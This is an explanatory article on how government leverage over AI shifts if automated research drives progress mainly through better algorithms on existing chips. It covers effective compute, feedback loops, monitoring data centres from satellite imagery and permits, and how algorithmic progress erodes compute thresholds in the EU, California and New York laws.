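# How governance leverage changes if software rather than hardware drives AI acceleration

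## What does it mean for software or hardware to drive AI progress?

A small number of companies make frontier AI systems, the most capable models of their time, and train and run them on very large numbers of specialised chips. Governments that want to influence how AI develops have focused heavily on those chips. They are expensive, officials can count them, and only a few firms can make the best ones, so a government can restrict who buys them or write a law that applies only to models that use more than a set amount of computation. Both approaches work to the extent that better AI requires more chips.

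AI can also progress without more chips, because researchers find methods that get more out of the chips a company already has. AI systems now do part of that research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a feedback loop that could follow, in which more capable AI does more research and that research produces more capable AI. If such a loop speeds up progress mainly through better methods, governance tools that target chips will detect less of that progress and slow it less. Estimating how much less requires a few concepts, mostly from economics.

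### What goes into a better model

Building a better AI model takes chips, algorithms, data and people. Chips do the arithmetic, which engineers count in single operations called FLOP. Algorithms are the procedures that turn this arithmetic into a trained model, and data is the text, code, images and worked problems that the model learns from. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the people's work into two roles. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which project gets the chips. Research engineers write the code, fix bugs and keep long runs from crashing. AI R&D automation means handing the work of either role to AI systems.

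"Hardware" in this debate means chips. "Software" is a looser term. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses it for every improvement that does not come from more computing power, including better training algorithms, synthetic data (model-generated material used to train other models) and adjustments to a model after its main training.

An AI company can use the same chip for training, experiments or inference. Training compute is the computation that goes into one final model for release. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas. It includes failed runs, models that are never released and what developers call "derisking runs", which are trials that prepare for a final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts these trials separately from the final run. Inference compute runs an existing model, whether to answer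 customers or to write code for the next model. A developer's R&D compute is its experiment compute plus the inference compute it uses for AI research.

Public discussion of what a model "cost to train" usually concerns the final run, and the final run is the smaller part of the bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with what their released models should have cost to train. OpenAI's final runs took 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024. Two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their totals when they went public, and their shares came to 12.3% and 22.6%. (These totals include the final run itself, which R&D compute in the sense just defined leaves out.)

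The percentages are shares of spending, but final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The OpenAI figure is also getting old. The company has committed to about $50 billion of compute of all kinds for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and its split may have changed. Still, three companies of very different size, in two countries, spent most of their research compute budgets on work other than the runs that a law on training compute would measure.

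### Effective compute

To compare gains from chips with gains from methods, researchers put both on one scale:

E = A × C

C is physical compute, the number of operations the chips perform. A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 in a base year. E is effective compute, the amount of physical compute someone using the base year's methods would need to get the same result.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in the base year, so that E is also 10^25. Over the next year its researchers find methods that reach the same capability with a third of the computation, so A is now 3. The company can run the same chips for the same time and train a model with an effective compute of 3 × 10^25. To match it, a rival using the old methods would need three times as many chips or three times as long. If the rival added chips, the two models might perform equally well, but an inspector who counted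 chips would notice only the rival's growth.

In practice the two factors have grown together. Davidson and colleagues, drawing on Epoch AI's estimates, put recent growth at 4.2-fold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms. Together these give growth of about 12.6-fold a year, which they round to tenfold. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to compare their contributions by logarithms, which attributes about 57% of the growth to compute and 43% to algorithms. An older paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), gives compute a slightly larger share. It estimates that effective compute had grown about 22-billion-fold since 2014, with slightly under two-thirds of that growth, again by logarithms, coming from physical compute.

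Some developers track their own effective compute, and the measure is good enough for planning, but it is cruder than the equation makes it look. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses the concept, acknowledges that it reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension. A method may help a lot in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones. Progress may also reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it makes new ones possible, and A does not distinguish between these effects.

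The dependence on scale is the biggest complication. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from an older type of neural network, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data. Both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. If this is right, A rose so quickly partly because C was also rising, and a company with a fixed stock of chips should not expect to keep tripling its efficiency every year by the same means.

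### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI can speed up its own development, which differ mostly in how long a gain takes to lead to more capable AI.

In the software loop, AI systems do the work of an AI company's research staff. They find better algorithms, the company uses these to train a better model, and that model takes over the research. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. Changes to an existing model, such as fine-tuning it on new examples, take much less time, and a few could in principle go from idea to test within a day.

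In the chip technology loop, AI would take over the cognitive work of improving chips at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. A better design doesn't help AI until factories have made it in quantity. Production can begin within weeks, but replacing the world's stock of chips takes much longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has been doubling roughly every twelve months, and if the stock grows at the same pace, factories need about a year to make as many chips as already exist.

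The chip production loop is the slowest because a new chip factory takes years to build. In this loop, robots and AI systems would mine the materials and build and run the factories, producing more chips rather than better ones.

Only the software loop can run on chips that are already installed. A chip that ran last month's training code can run this month's, so nobody has to order, ship or install anything. The loop still needs chips for its experiments and its AI researchers, but it can use the existing stock, whereas the other two loops produce nothing without a flow of new deliveries.

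A loop can also be too weak to sustain acceleration. According to Davidson and colleagues, progress accelerates if doubling the input to a loop more than doubles its output, because the next doubling then has more than twice as much to draw on and arrives sooner. For software, they cite an estimate that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their odds for software are close to even because that range extends well to either side of 1.

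| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months for a new model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. The odds exclude regulation and other human obstacles, so they are the odds a government would face if it did nothing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, was similarly undecided after two of its researchers wrote a paper on the subject with seven other economists. They considered whether an acceleration might fizzle out because of shortages of data, experiments, or compute for training and inference. They did not find overwhelming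 evidence for any of these explanations and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The software loop will probably start first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. It also involves the fewest parties, since the owners of existing chips and algorithms, most of them in the United States, could run it by themselves. Improving chips would require cooperation from suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a large expansion of chip production would draw in miners, builders and power companies in many more countries. A government could intervene at any of those firms.

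### Labour and compute in software progress

How fast the software loop turns depends on what software progress is made of. A simple model, common in forecasts of AI development, gives it two ingredients:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^a × R&D compute^b

Labour is research work done by humans or AI. The exponents show how much each ingredient matters when the other stays fixed. If a is 0.5, quadrupling labour on the same chips doubles the speed of progress, and if b is 0.5, quadrupling compute with the same labour does too. If b is 0, the amount of compute makes no difference to research. If b is high, a company short of chips gains little from adding human or AI researchers.

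Nobody has measured these exponents well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a version that replaces R&D compute with a company's total compute. It assumes the two exponents sum to between 0.8 and 1, with labour's share of the sum between 0.12 and 0.35. Its author, Thomas Kwa, describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses". In the middle of those ranges, a is about 0.2 and b is about 0.7. Ten times the labour would then speed up software progress by a factor of 1.6, while ten times the compute would speed it up by a factor of nearly 5.

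In a later note on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) guesses that overall research would go twice as fast if researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. In the simple model with compute held fixed, this implies an a of about 0.55, so ten times the labour would make progress 3.5 times as fast. The two notes may define labour slightly differently, but METR's guesses, made within six months of each other, give values of a that differ by more than a factor of two. This parameter determines how much research can speed up without more compute.

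AI systems that do research also run on chips, which complicates the model. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore separates the compute used for experiments from the compute that runs these systems. If each AI researcher takes a fixed amount of compute to run, a company's artificial workforce equals its inference compute divided by that amount. Better algorithms enlarge this workforce without new chips, but they don't add compute for experiments in the same way. If labour grows while experiment compute stays fixed, the outcome of a software-led acceleration depends on how well the extra labour can make up for the limited compute.

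Economists use the term "elasticity of substitution" for how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute. The simple model sets it at exactly 1, which means enough labour can always make up for scarce compute, though each further cut in compute takes more labour to offset. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are. The value for AI is disputed.

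The model also leaves out the fact that ideas tend to get harder to find. Kwa's full version includes this effect through a third exponent, somewhere between 0.3 and 1. If the exponent is 0.5, a company needs about 41% more research output after each doubling of algorithmic efficiency to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

### What a government can get hold of

Governance leverage is the ability of a government or other outside body to see, slow, steer or stop AI development, or to deny it to someone. A policy can provide one of these abilities without the others. A duty to report large training runs only lets officials see them. A general limit on new data centres would slow everyone, including companies that officials know little about. Steering changes what developers work on. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP),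 a Washington think tank, proposes that the government set risk thresholds for automated research and give companies that cross one incentives to move compute and talent into new applications of AI. Stopping means halting a particular project or a whole kind of research. Denial is selective, as when an export control keeps chips from one country while companies elsewhere can still buy them.

Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are scarce physical objects. Each chip sits in one building, does one job at a time, draws power, and comes from a factory that keeps records of its customers. By contrast, once one company has worked out a better training method, others can copy it for free without taking it from the first. Finding the method may have taken thousands of experiments, but Denain and Wu point out that followers can skip many of these by reading publications, picking up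 rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves, or learning that something is possible. If followers do save this way, final training runs should make up a larger share of their research computing. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction but Z.ai's 12.3% does not, so the size of the saving remains unclear. A copied method still needs chips to run on, so whoever controls the chips has some say over how the copier uses it.

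Actual progress mixes the routes. An acceleration is "software-led" if the extra speed comes mainly from better algorithms, data and tools on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and "hardware-led" if it comes mainly from more or better chips. At the recent rates of 4.2 for chips and 3 for algorithms, effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year. If AI researchers raised the second figure to 10 while chip growth stayed the same, effective compute would grow 42-fold a year. Chips would still supply 38% of the growth, measured in logarithms as before, but none of the acceleration.

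The main driver of AI progress can also change over time. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software gains come quickly but slow after about three orders of magnitude, and further progress then depends on new chips and factories. During the fast phase, a government would lose much of the leverage that chips give it. It would recover some afterwards, but by then the AI systems would be far more capable than the ones it had set out to govern.

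## Why do chips give governments a hold on hardware-led progress?

Before more or better chips can improve a company's AI models, someone has to make the chips, ship them, build a data center to house them and supply it with power. Officials can watch or block each of those steps. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard case for using this leverage. Sastry, Heim and their colleagues differ over which policies are desirable, but they all argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. The industry has changed a lot since the paper was published in February 2024.

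### The four properties in 2026

Compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together, and those need a large building, cooling and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, whose servers drew more than 25 megawatts. Large clusters have since become much easier to detect. In late 2026 the largest site by computing power, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 946 megawatts of IT power (the power available to the computers themselves), according to Epoch AI.

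Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. Ideas are harder to withhold. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. The clearest case of exclusion in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year, and a shortage of this memory keeps it from making more. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output of computing power could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

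Compute is also easy to measure, though counting chips isn't enough. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are about a quarter of Nvidia's expected 5.9 million, but less than 4% in H100 equivalents, which adjust for speed (880,000 against 23 million). This unit ignores memory, networking and software, so it probably makes Huawei look stronger than it is, but research talent has no comparable unit.

Because the supply chain is concentrated, officials have only a few companies to deal with. Chipmakers print the finest patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and only the Dutch firm ASML has developed commercial ones. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) notes that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Using ASML's history as a guide, it takes the late 2030s as the starting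 point for any forecast of commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines. The Chinese startup Langdao Silex recently showed a prototype light source, one component of such a machine, and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. According to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, October 2026), the prototype's reported performance is far below what a factory needs, and experts doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade.

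ASML's position is less secure in the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Shanghai company has begun mass production of these machines and plans deliveries this year. However, James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at only five machines a year, against ASML's 130.

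Further down the chain, TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips designed by other companies, had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, according to figures cited by Sastry and colleagues. It still makes Nvidia's newest chips, and a teardown even found TSMC silicon in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. Chip design has become less concentrated, since Google and Amazon now equip many of their data centres with chips they designed themselves.

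### How outsiders watch clusters

Chip sales give a rough total of the world's AI computing power. The total in Epoch AI's sales database, which is built from financial reports and analysts' estimates, passed 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An international chip registry, an option Sastry and colleagues discuss, would also record where the chips went, which sales figures don't show.

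Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers, so a government can require those providers to check who their large customers are and to report very large jobs. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that a provider can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, as well as the internet traffic, without reading the customer's data. The traffic can help distinguish training from serving the public, because a training cluster mostly reads from local storage, while a cluster that serves the public constantly exchanges data with the internet. The United States briefly had a related requirement under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which made companies report the location and computing power of large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

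Without such duties, outsiders depend on permits and satellite images. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. Applications often include blueprints too. Satellite images show the generators, the electrical substation and the cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts turn these into an estimate:

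1. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans.
2. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts this into cooling capacity, which indicates how much power the computers can use.
3. From records of what the owner has been buying, they infer the type of chip, and they divide the power by what each chip and its share of the server need.

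The analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha. The model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI's cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of other available values, but the analysts had tuned the model on those same comparisons, so its error on a new site could be larger. They expect 80% of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Misreading an image can cause a larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

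The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. At that pace, an error of a factor of 1.4 equals about three and a half months of growth, which is tolerable for a warning system that looks a year or two ahead. Chip type matters as well. Record electrical capacity has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so someone who tracked electricity alone would understate the growth in computing.

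Coverage is the bigger weakness. Epoch AI's database accounted for an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The rest is included in sales totals, but the database doesn't show where it is. Even at known sites, the analysts often can't tell who is using the chips, because many rental contracts are secret. A government could do better than a small research group relying on public sources, because it can demand sales records and contracts at home and use its own satellites abroad.

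### A timeline for a hardware-led jump

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, shows how much warning governments can get of a large build. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the site's eight buildings now hold the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100 chips. That is nearly 13 times the capacity of the largest site in August 2024, shortly after work at Abilene began.

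Electricity can take the longest. According to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*, the average wait for a 100-megawatt grid connection in Northern Virginia is seven years, and most manufacturers need two to four years to deliver a large transformer. Abilene avoided some of these delays because it had a substation from 2022 and its developer, Crusoe, put gas turbines on the site. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, dates the first turbine order to December 2024 and the air permit application to January 2025.

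The last column counts the months left until a developer finishes a new model, assuming it waits until all eight buildings are running and then trains one model for three months, the typical delay given earlier for a new model. The dates up to September 2025 come largely from company statements and filings, and the later ones are partly estimates.

| Stage | Date at Abilene | What outsiders could see | Months left |
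|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | May 2024 | Bare ground in free satellite images | 32 |
| Permit application for turbines | January 2025 | Public filing on power generation | 25 |
| First chips arrive | June 2025 | Company statement; cooling units in place | 20 |
| First building runs | September 2025 | Company announcement; finished building | 16 |
| Four buildings run | May 2026 | Finished buildings; an Oracle statement on capacity | 8 |
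| All eight run, training starts | November 2026 | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings | 3 |
| Training ends | February 2027 | Nothing outside the building | 0 |

The chip order is missing because the buyer and supplier can keep its date private. Outsiders usually learn of sales from company accounts, and Epoch AI assumes that chips come into use about a quarter after they are sold. Sales data alone would therefore give about six months' notice of a finished model. A regulator who could see the supplier's orders would know sooner.

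A government's options change as the project proceeds. Early on, it could have held up this project by refusing a permit. The site then filled in stages, and Oracle had handed over only six of the eight buildings by September 2026, so a government that stopped chip deliveries could have kept the site below full size well into 2026. To halt work on chips already installed, it would have needed authority over a running site. The last three months are the hardest to observe, because the cooling fans run whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. Oracle might notice the difference in network traffic, but it would need a reason to report it. The developer releases the model only after testing, and can use the finished model internally before then.

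Dates read from images can be off by months. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but a month later Oracle's figure for working capacity still matched only the first two buildings. Early signs of expansion can also turn out to be wrong. OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* warns that plans can change even after construction has begun.

Other builders have moved faster. At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025. The first cluster was running by October, and the site reached about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. With three months added for training, governments would have about 19 months of warning instead of 32. The company saved time by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker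 there.

A developer can also get computing power without building a data center. Anthropic, for example, began using Colossus 2 in June 2026 under an agreement with the site's owner. A change of tenant can't be seen in overhead images, so an outsider who wants to know which developer is about to jump ahead has to track contracts as well as buildings.

### Limits of the hold

Smuggling weakens exclusion, but controls on memory and machines can leak quite badly and still preserve a large gap in computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips will use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Yet even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's customers can still have a lot of compute in absolute terms. The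 company's 2026 output of 880,000 H100 equivalents is more than the largest data centre in the world held in May.

Small sites are easier to overlook. Epoch AI says it could be missing a significant amount of compute in data centres below 100 megawatts. One building at Abilene, at 103 megawatts, holds about 127,000 H100 equivalents, which would have made it the largest AI site in the world in September 2024. A developer that spread its chips over ten sites of about this size would be harder to spot, although communication between distant sites makes training less efficient. Sastry and colleagues accept that detection would become harder if decentralised training became practical. Building design also affects detection. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, and one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

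A military site would remove several sources of evidence, because its owner need not publish permits, announce capacity to investors or rent from a commercial cloud. Satellites might still detect its construction and heat, as they do at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. Analysts dated the first working building there to June 2025 from the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also draws on a local government notice and a reported occupancy rate for the server racks, which a secret site would not provide. Building underground would also hide the fans, at considerable extra cost. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues found underground data centres but no demonstrated case of an AI supercomputer in one.

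If China built its own chip supply chain, Beijing, rather than foreign governments, would have the power to count the chips made there and cut off their supply. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and that Huawei's foundry, SMIC, will not get past the 5-nanometre class this decade. If China does eventually build the whole chain, a few Chinese companies will probably dominate it, much as ASML and TSMC dominate the present one, and its chips would be as easy to count as any others.

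## How fast do better algorithms wear away compute thresholds?

A legal compute threshold uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. Developers have extra duties for models trained with more compute than the threshold, and usually not for others. The threshold stays fixed until someone amends it, but the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as algorithms and data improve. How long a threshold continues to cover the capabilities that worried its drafters depends on how fast that requirement falls, and published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of twenty.

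### The thresholds in late 2026

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Their definitions are nearly identical and count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

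| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | "Frontier model" status, with transparency and incident-reporting duties | In force since January 2026 |
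| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | "Frontier model" status, with similar duties, and more of them for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York opened its registration portal for large developers in November, and according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), an Illinois law follows in 2027. None of these laws forbids training a model above the threshold, though some proposals would. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines an international agreement under which states would ban training runs above a set size. Erosion of the threshold would do more damage under such an agreement, because a model that slipped under the limit would escape a ban rather than only paperwork.

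### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose the compute needed for some fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it has fallen by a factor of g^t. The time it takes to fall by a factor of F is then

t = ln F / ln g

A tenfold fall in the compute required (F = 10) brings a capability that once took 10^27 FLOP down to the American thresholds of 10^26. A thousandfold fall takes a capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^23, which a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips could perform in about a year. This assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its peak of about 10^15 operations a second.

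| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | Time for a tenfold fall | Time from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP | The same, at twice the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 1.7 years | 10 months |

The last column shows what would happen if AI researchers doubled the pace of software progress. Each year would then bring two years' worth of improvements, so the required compute would fall by a factor of g² instead of g. A threefold yearly fall, for example, would become ninefold. Since ln(g²) is 2 ln g, all the times in the table would halve.

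A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s three months. After a thousandfold fall in the compute needed for the same capability, 32 H100s could do the job in that time, and outsiders would have little reason to notice them.

According to Barnett, officials can respond to falling compute needs by lowering the threshold, as long as dangerous models still require clusters that officials already monitor. Lowering it no longer helps once a dangerous model can be produced on a small, unmonitored cluster. Barnett expects that governing AI through compute would be infeasible by the time a single consumer graphics card is enough.

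### Why the estimates run from 3× to 60×

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers models released between 2012 and 2023. The figure applies only to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. It excludes post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length, although much of the progress since late 2024 has come from that phase. The estimate is also imprecise even for pre-training. A recalculation with newer data gave a 95% confidence interval from 1.5× to 64×.

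The sixtyfold figure comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and measured how quickly followers matched a capability that someone else had already reached:

1. Pick a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
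2. Find the models that reached this score with less training compute than any model before them.
3. Fit a line through their compute and release dates, which gives a yearly rate of decline.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the rates.

The median rate was 16×. The average, weighted by how much Scher trusted each score level, was 57×, which the title rounds to 60×. The average is higher largely because of one score level where the rate was about 30,000×. The line for that level starts with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, although nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another large model, the average fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×, so the median seems more robust. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval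 from 2× to 200×.

A critic commenting on Scher's post objected that newer models get more training aimed at benchmarks, and that reasoning models use extra compute for every answer, which isn't counted as training compute. Both are reasons to think Scher's 16× estimate is somewhat high. But the same critic expected the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model to fall about 13-fold over the following year, which is much closer to 16× than to 3×.

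Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, tries to estimate algorithmic progress across all training compute, including post-training. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak, since developers rarely publish their compute and most estimates therefore rest on a few dozen models. Ho's own earlier work also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued could have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold. A simpler comparison implies a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard test of general knowledge.

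Other estimates are near 3×, though they don't all measure the same thing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5× from two families of open models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) presents three estimates that imply the required compute halves every six to eight months. One of the three, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the computation needed to run a model rather than train it, and reducing that doesn't move any model across a training threshold.

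How fast thresholds erode depends on the catch-up rate, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Progress at the frontier, meaning how much more capable the best model becomes on the same compute, is probably slower, because followers, unlike pioneers, can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. A catch-up rate of 10× to 20× a year is therefore a better working assumption for thresholds than the historical 3×. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in nine months to a year.

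The formula also assumes that g stays constant as the required compute falls, which may be too pessimistic at small scales. Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Ho notes that in the experiments comparing the transformer with the older LSTM, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements behave like this, someone with eight H100s gains less from them than a large company does, and a frontier capability will take longer to reach a single server than the table indicates. The doubled pace in the last column would also be doubtful, at least on a fixed stock of chips.

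However, Ho attributes most recent progress to better data, and it isn't clear that better data depends on scale in the same way. Models kept improving in the year before the essay even though training compute grew little, and Ho thinks data explains this better than scale does.

### Gains that come after the count

Compute for a threshold is measured during training, but what users and developers do with the finished model can raise its capabilities further. In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these improvements non-model gains and describe three kinds that already matter.

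An inference gain comes from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A Qwen model with only four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique that generates many attempts and repeatedly merges them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Such gains are becoming easier to obtain. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a finding from November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

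A systems gain comes from what engineers build around the model, such as tools, elaborate instructions, or teams of agents that check one another's work. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Anthropic's Claude Code for hacking. Goemans and colleagues stress that such methods spread easily once someone has worked them out.

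An asset gain requires something the developer doesn't have, such as specialised hardware, classified data on software flaws or a government's knowledge of nuclear physics. The size of the gain is hard to know because those who hold such assets keep them secret. To show how large it could be, Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

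The American laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but this closes only part of the gap. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in that analysis, so adding it rarely changes which side of a threshold a model falls on. Longer answers and better tools involve no training, but their effect can still be large. In the estimates that Ho collects, a single post-training improvement usually helps as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. At g = 10, an improvement equivalent to a tenfold increase causes a full year's erosion at once.

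One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and most other well-known examples ran on models at or near the frontier, so regulators are right to watch those models. Goemans and colleagues accept that base models still matter and want other oversight to complement model-level rules. They worry that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach dangerous capabilities by adding tools and inference, even if the best results still need a frontier model. Barnett adds that if dangerous inference gains need a lot of compute, they may be possible only on large clusters that officials already monitor.

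### What the thresholds still catch

The leading companies remain far above the thresholds. At 40% utilisation, the chips at the Stargate site in Abilene could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. A three-month training run there would use roughly 3 × 10^27 operations, thirty times the American thresholds and three hundred times the European one. Spending on compute is also still rising, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

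A law that uses a compute threshold to identify whoever has the most capable models can still work after algorithms improve a lot. A company that can reproduce last year's model with a tenth of the compute will normally use the rest to train a better one. And if a new method helps everyone equally, the largest cluster keeps the same proportional advantage over a single server. The law would probably work in a software-led acceleration too, since a developer with a million chips has little reason to leave most of them out of its biggest run. But the threshold wouldn't reflect the acceleration, because it counts only physical compute.

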